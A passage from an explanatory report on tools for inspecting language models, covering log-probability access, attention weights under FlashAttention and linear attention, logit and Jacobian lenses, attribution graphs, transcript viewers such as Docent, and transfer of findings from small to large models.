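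Models that officially support log probabilities don't always return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off usually got the log probability of each token the model had produced. But requesting two or more candidates per token caused a server error with some of these models, so a tool could have shown a heatmap but not a list of alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

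Turning reasoning off also changes what the user is inspecting. A model may give "yes" a probability of 0.6 when it answers at once but reach "no" after reasoning, so the 0.6 is a poor measure of the reasoned answer's reliability. Pasting the reasoned answer into a model with reasoning off doesn't solve the problem. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones when measured without the prompt that had produced the answers, and leaving out the reasoning could have a similar effect.

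### What open-weight models allow

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the temperature, record the log probability of every token, including those in the reasoning, and read or change any internal value. The best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, and it grew each day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

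Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates exclude unreleased models.

Few people can inspect the leading open models themselves, because the models are so large. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, so a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 0.3% of them. Tufanov and colleagues tested the LM Transparency Tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters, about 1% of Kimi K3's size.

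### Attention weights that the software never stores

A tool may have no attention weights to display even when the model's parameters are available. Most current software computes attention with fast code such as FlashAttention, which processes the text in blocks and never stores the full grid of weights. In the earlier example, "She" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "nurse", "doctor" and "question", and raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. The fast code might process "nurse" and "doctor" first. It keeps a running total, 10.11, and a running sum of value vectors, 7.39 times that of "nurse" plus 2.72 times that of "doctor". It then adds the terms for "question" to both and divides the vector sum by the final total, 11.11. The result is the same as before, but the software never calculates the weight of 0.67 for "nurse".

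An explorer can switch to slower code that stores the weights, but long texts make this impractical. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads that reads 100,000 tokens has

64 × 64 × 100,000² ≈ 4 × 10¹³ attention weights,

which take up about 82 terabytes at two bytes each. Leaving out the half that must be zero still leaves 41 terabytes. The Wikipedia article that Seo and colleagues used to illustrate the problem of scale needed 1.4 gigabytes.

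Recomputing only what the user asks to see is more practical. The attention weights of one selected token take 0.8 gigabytes across all heads and layers, while its weights in a single head take only 0.2 megabytes. This suits someone who already knows which token to examine, but not someone looking for patterns across the whole text.

Some newer models use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selected part of the earlier text, perhaps 2,000 of 100,000 tokens. This makes the attention weights easier to store. However, a separate component often selects the tokens, and a view of the weights alone can't show why a token was left out.

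Linear attention has no grid of weights. As the model processes text, it adds each token's information to a summary of fixed size, which it uses when processing later tokens. If the vectors have 128 entries, the summary in one head has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. A tool can estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the summary, but these estimates can be negative and need not add up to 1, so users can't read them as attention weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews open-weight models including Qwen 3.5, which combines linear attention layers with ordinary ones. An explorer built for ordinary attention would have no weights to display for the linear layers.

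In most models, each layer adds its results to a single running vector per token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Kimi K3 also uses attention between layers, so a layer can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers. Flow diagrams like the one in InTraVisTo assume a single running vector and would need a new calculation for this model.

### Predictions at every layer

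Some interfaces avoid these problems by showing what the model would predict at each layer. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes a token's vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token.

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool that uses the logit lens to show how a model's predictions developed during training. Users move a slider through saved versions of the model, and a grid shows the leading prediction at each layer and position. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the leading prediction in the final version of Pythia-70M, a very small research model, is "business" at layer 3, "capital" at layer 4 and "Tokyo" at layers 5 and 6. "Tokyo" first took the lead at training step 8,000 but lost it for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000.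 Its probability was only 0.08 at the end of training, at step 143,000.

The tool also shows that compressing a model to fit on a small computer can change its predictions. When Okada and colleagues stored Pythia-70M's parameters at one byte each instead of four, the top prediction in the last layer matched the original model's in only 52% of cases, or 71% with a more careful method. At two bytes, it always matched. If larger models behave the same way, a user inspecting a heavily compressed copy may see predictions the original would not make.

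Okada and colleagues evaluated the tool's numerical accuracy and speed and included a few case studies, but they did not test whether it helps people understand a model better. They also warn that an accurate calculation can still be a poor guide to what the model is doing, because predictions from intermediate layers can be unreliable.

One reason is that early layers may represent information differently from the last one. InTraVisTo adjusts for this by blending two decoders, one based on how the model turns tokens into vectors and the other on how it turns vectors into output. In a 32-layer model, for example, Brunello and colleagues' formula gives the input decoder 75% of the weight at layer 8 and 25% at layer 24.

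### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in 2026, corrects for the same problem by estimating how changes at one layer affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how much each entry of one vector changes when another vector changes slightly. The lens multiplies an intermediate vector by this table before converting the result into tokens.

Suppose a model's vectors have two entries. In the last layer, a large first entry means "fire" and a large second entry means "water". An earlier layer uses the opposite order, and the layers in between swap the entries. If the earlier vector is (1, 3), the logit lens incorrectly decodes it as "water". The Jacobian lens first converts it to (3, 1), then correctly decodes it as "fire".

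Users can explore *jacobian lens*, a collection of ready-made lenses for particular models, on Neuronpedia, a website for examining the internals of language models. The forum post *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI …* describes a similar tool that an independent developer built in 48 hours. When the model was asked to describe a symbol made of three curving lines of water, the words "ocean", "sea" and "surf" appeared in its middle layers before its final answer, "waves". Inserting "fire" into those layers moved the answer towards heat.

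The lens shows only part of what the model uses. *J-Space* describes how Anthropic's researchers changed the representation of a passage's language. Claude then answered a question with "Victor Hugo", apparently treating the passage as French, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. Someone relying on the lens to predict the continuation could have expected French. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, also cautions that the set of concepts the lens can express only approximates the model's internal representation.

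No study seems to have tested whether the Jacobian lens, or another recent Anthropic method called natural language autoencoders, helps people predict a model's answers or find its errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to explain a model's internal values in ordinary language. Its descriptions are easy to read, but there is reason for caution because Karvonen and colleagues found that a tool of this general kind did not improve AI agents' predictions.

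### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how concepts inside a model combine to produce an answer. Each point is a feature, like those for names in the "Aunt Sally" example, and each line shows how much one feature contributed to another. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin, which suggests that the model identified the state first. Researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with those for another state, and the model named that state's capital.

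Neuronpedia lets users create and explore attribution graphs for some open-weight models. Users can click on a feature to see the texts that activate it, and group related features to simplify the graph. For Claude, outsiders can only view graphs that Anthropic has published, because making a new one requires the model's parameters.

Attribution graphs have limits even for researchers with full access. They take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues developed their calculations to explain this. Users must also trust the feature labels, which may be too narrow when based on a few example texts, as HeadVis showed for the roles of attention heads. No published experiment seems to have compared people's predictions with and without an attribution graph.

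### Reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) produce long records of their actions. Reading this text requires no access to the model's internal values, but it is slow. Google Cloud equates 100 tokens with roughly 60 to 80 words, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes four to six hours to read at 240 words per minute.

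Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to summarise and search agent transcripts. The user describes a behaviour, such as working around an error message, and the tool looks for matching passages. Since the model can overlook or misread a passage, users should also read some transcripts chosen at random. If 5% of the transcripts contain the behaviour, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

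Companies limit what these viewers can show. The section on GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes encrypted reasoning that the API returns to developers, who can send it back to the model but can't read it. Anthropic's API can return a summary of Claude's reasoning, while open-weight models provide the full text. An agent's actions are easier to obtain than its reasoning because whoever runs the agent's tools can record its calls to them.

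Palod and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing reasoning viewers. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged its answers somewhat more accurately than people who saw only the answers, but the groups were small, the problems were short exam questions, and there was no search tool. There seems to be no controlled study of Docent or a similar viewer. Researchers could run one by planting known incidents in a set of transcripts and counting how many incidents people find in the same amount of time with and without the tool.

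### From a small open model to a large closed one

Most people who inspect a model's internals will therefore use a small open model and want to know whether the result applies to the larger one they work with. Specific findings often don't carry over, even between closely related models. The three Pythia models in LensLapse were trained on the same texts in the same order and differ mainly in size. All three learned to predict "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan, but only the largest, with 160 million parameters, learned to predict "Paris" in another test, and the probability it gave that answer later fell. Attention patterns also vary with size. Strong attention sinks were far more common in the largest Llama model that Barbero and colleagues examined than in the smallest.

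An inspection method that works on one model may not work on another. In the independent test of the Jacobian lens, it was more useful on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters than on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion. It clearly outperformed the logit lens on the Llama and Qwen models but was hardly better on any Pythia model. This was a quick test with few prompts, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also reports disappointing results on an older model. A model's design may therefore matter more than its size, and companies rarely publish the full designs of their closed models.

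The general limits of attention views carry over to other models better than findings about particular heads, because the limits follow from how attention works. In any model that multiplies attention weights by value vectors, a large weight can have a small effect. But a claim that a particular head links pronouns to occupations applies only to the model containing that head.

Inspecting a small model can still suggest what to test on a large one. For example, the line from "She" to "nurse" in GPT-2 is a reason to test whether a current closed model also associates occupations with genders. A user can send the closed model both versions of the sentence 30 times each, count how often its answer links the pronoun to the nurse, and compare the difference with the effect of harmless rewordings. This would show whether the closed model behaves like GPT-2, but not whether the internal cause is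 the same.
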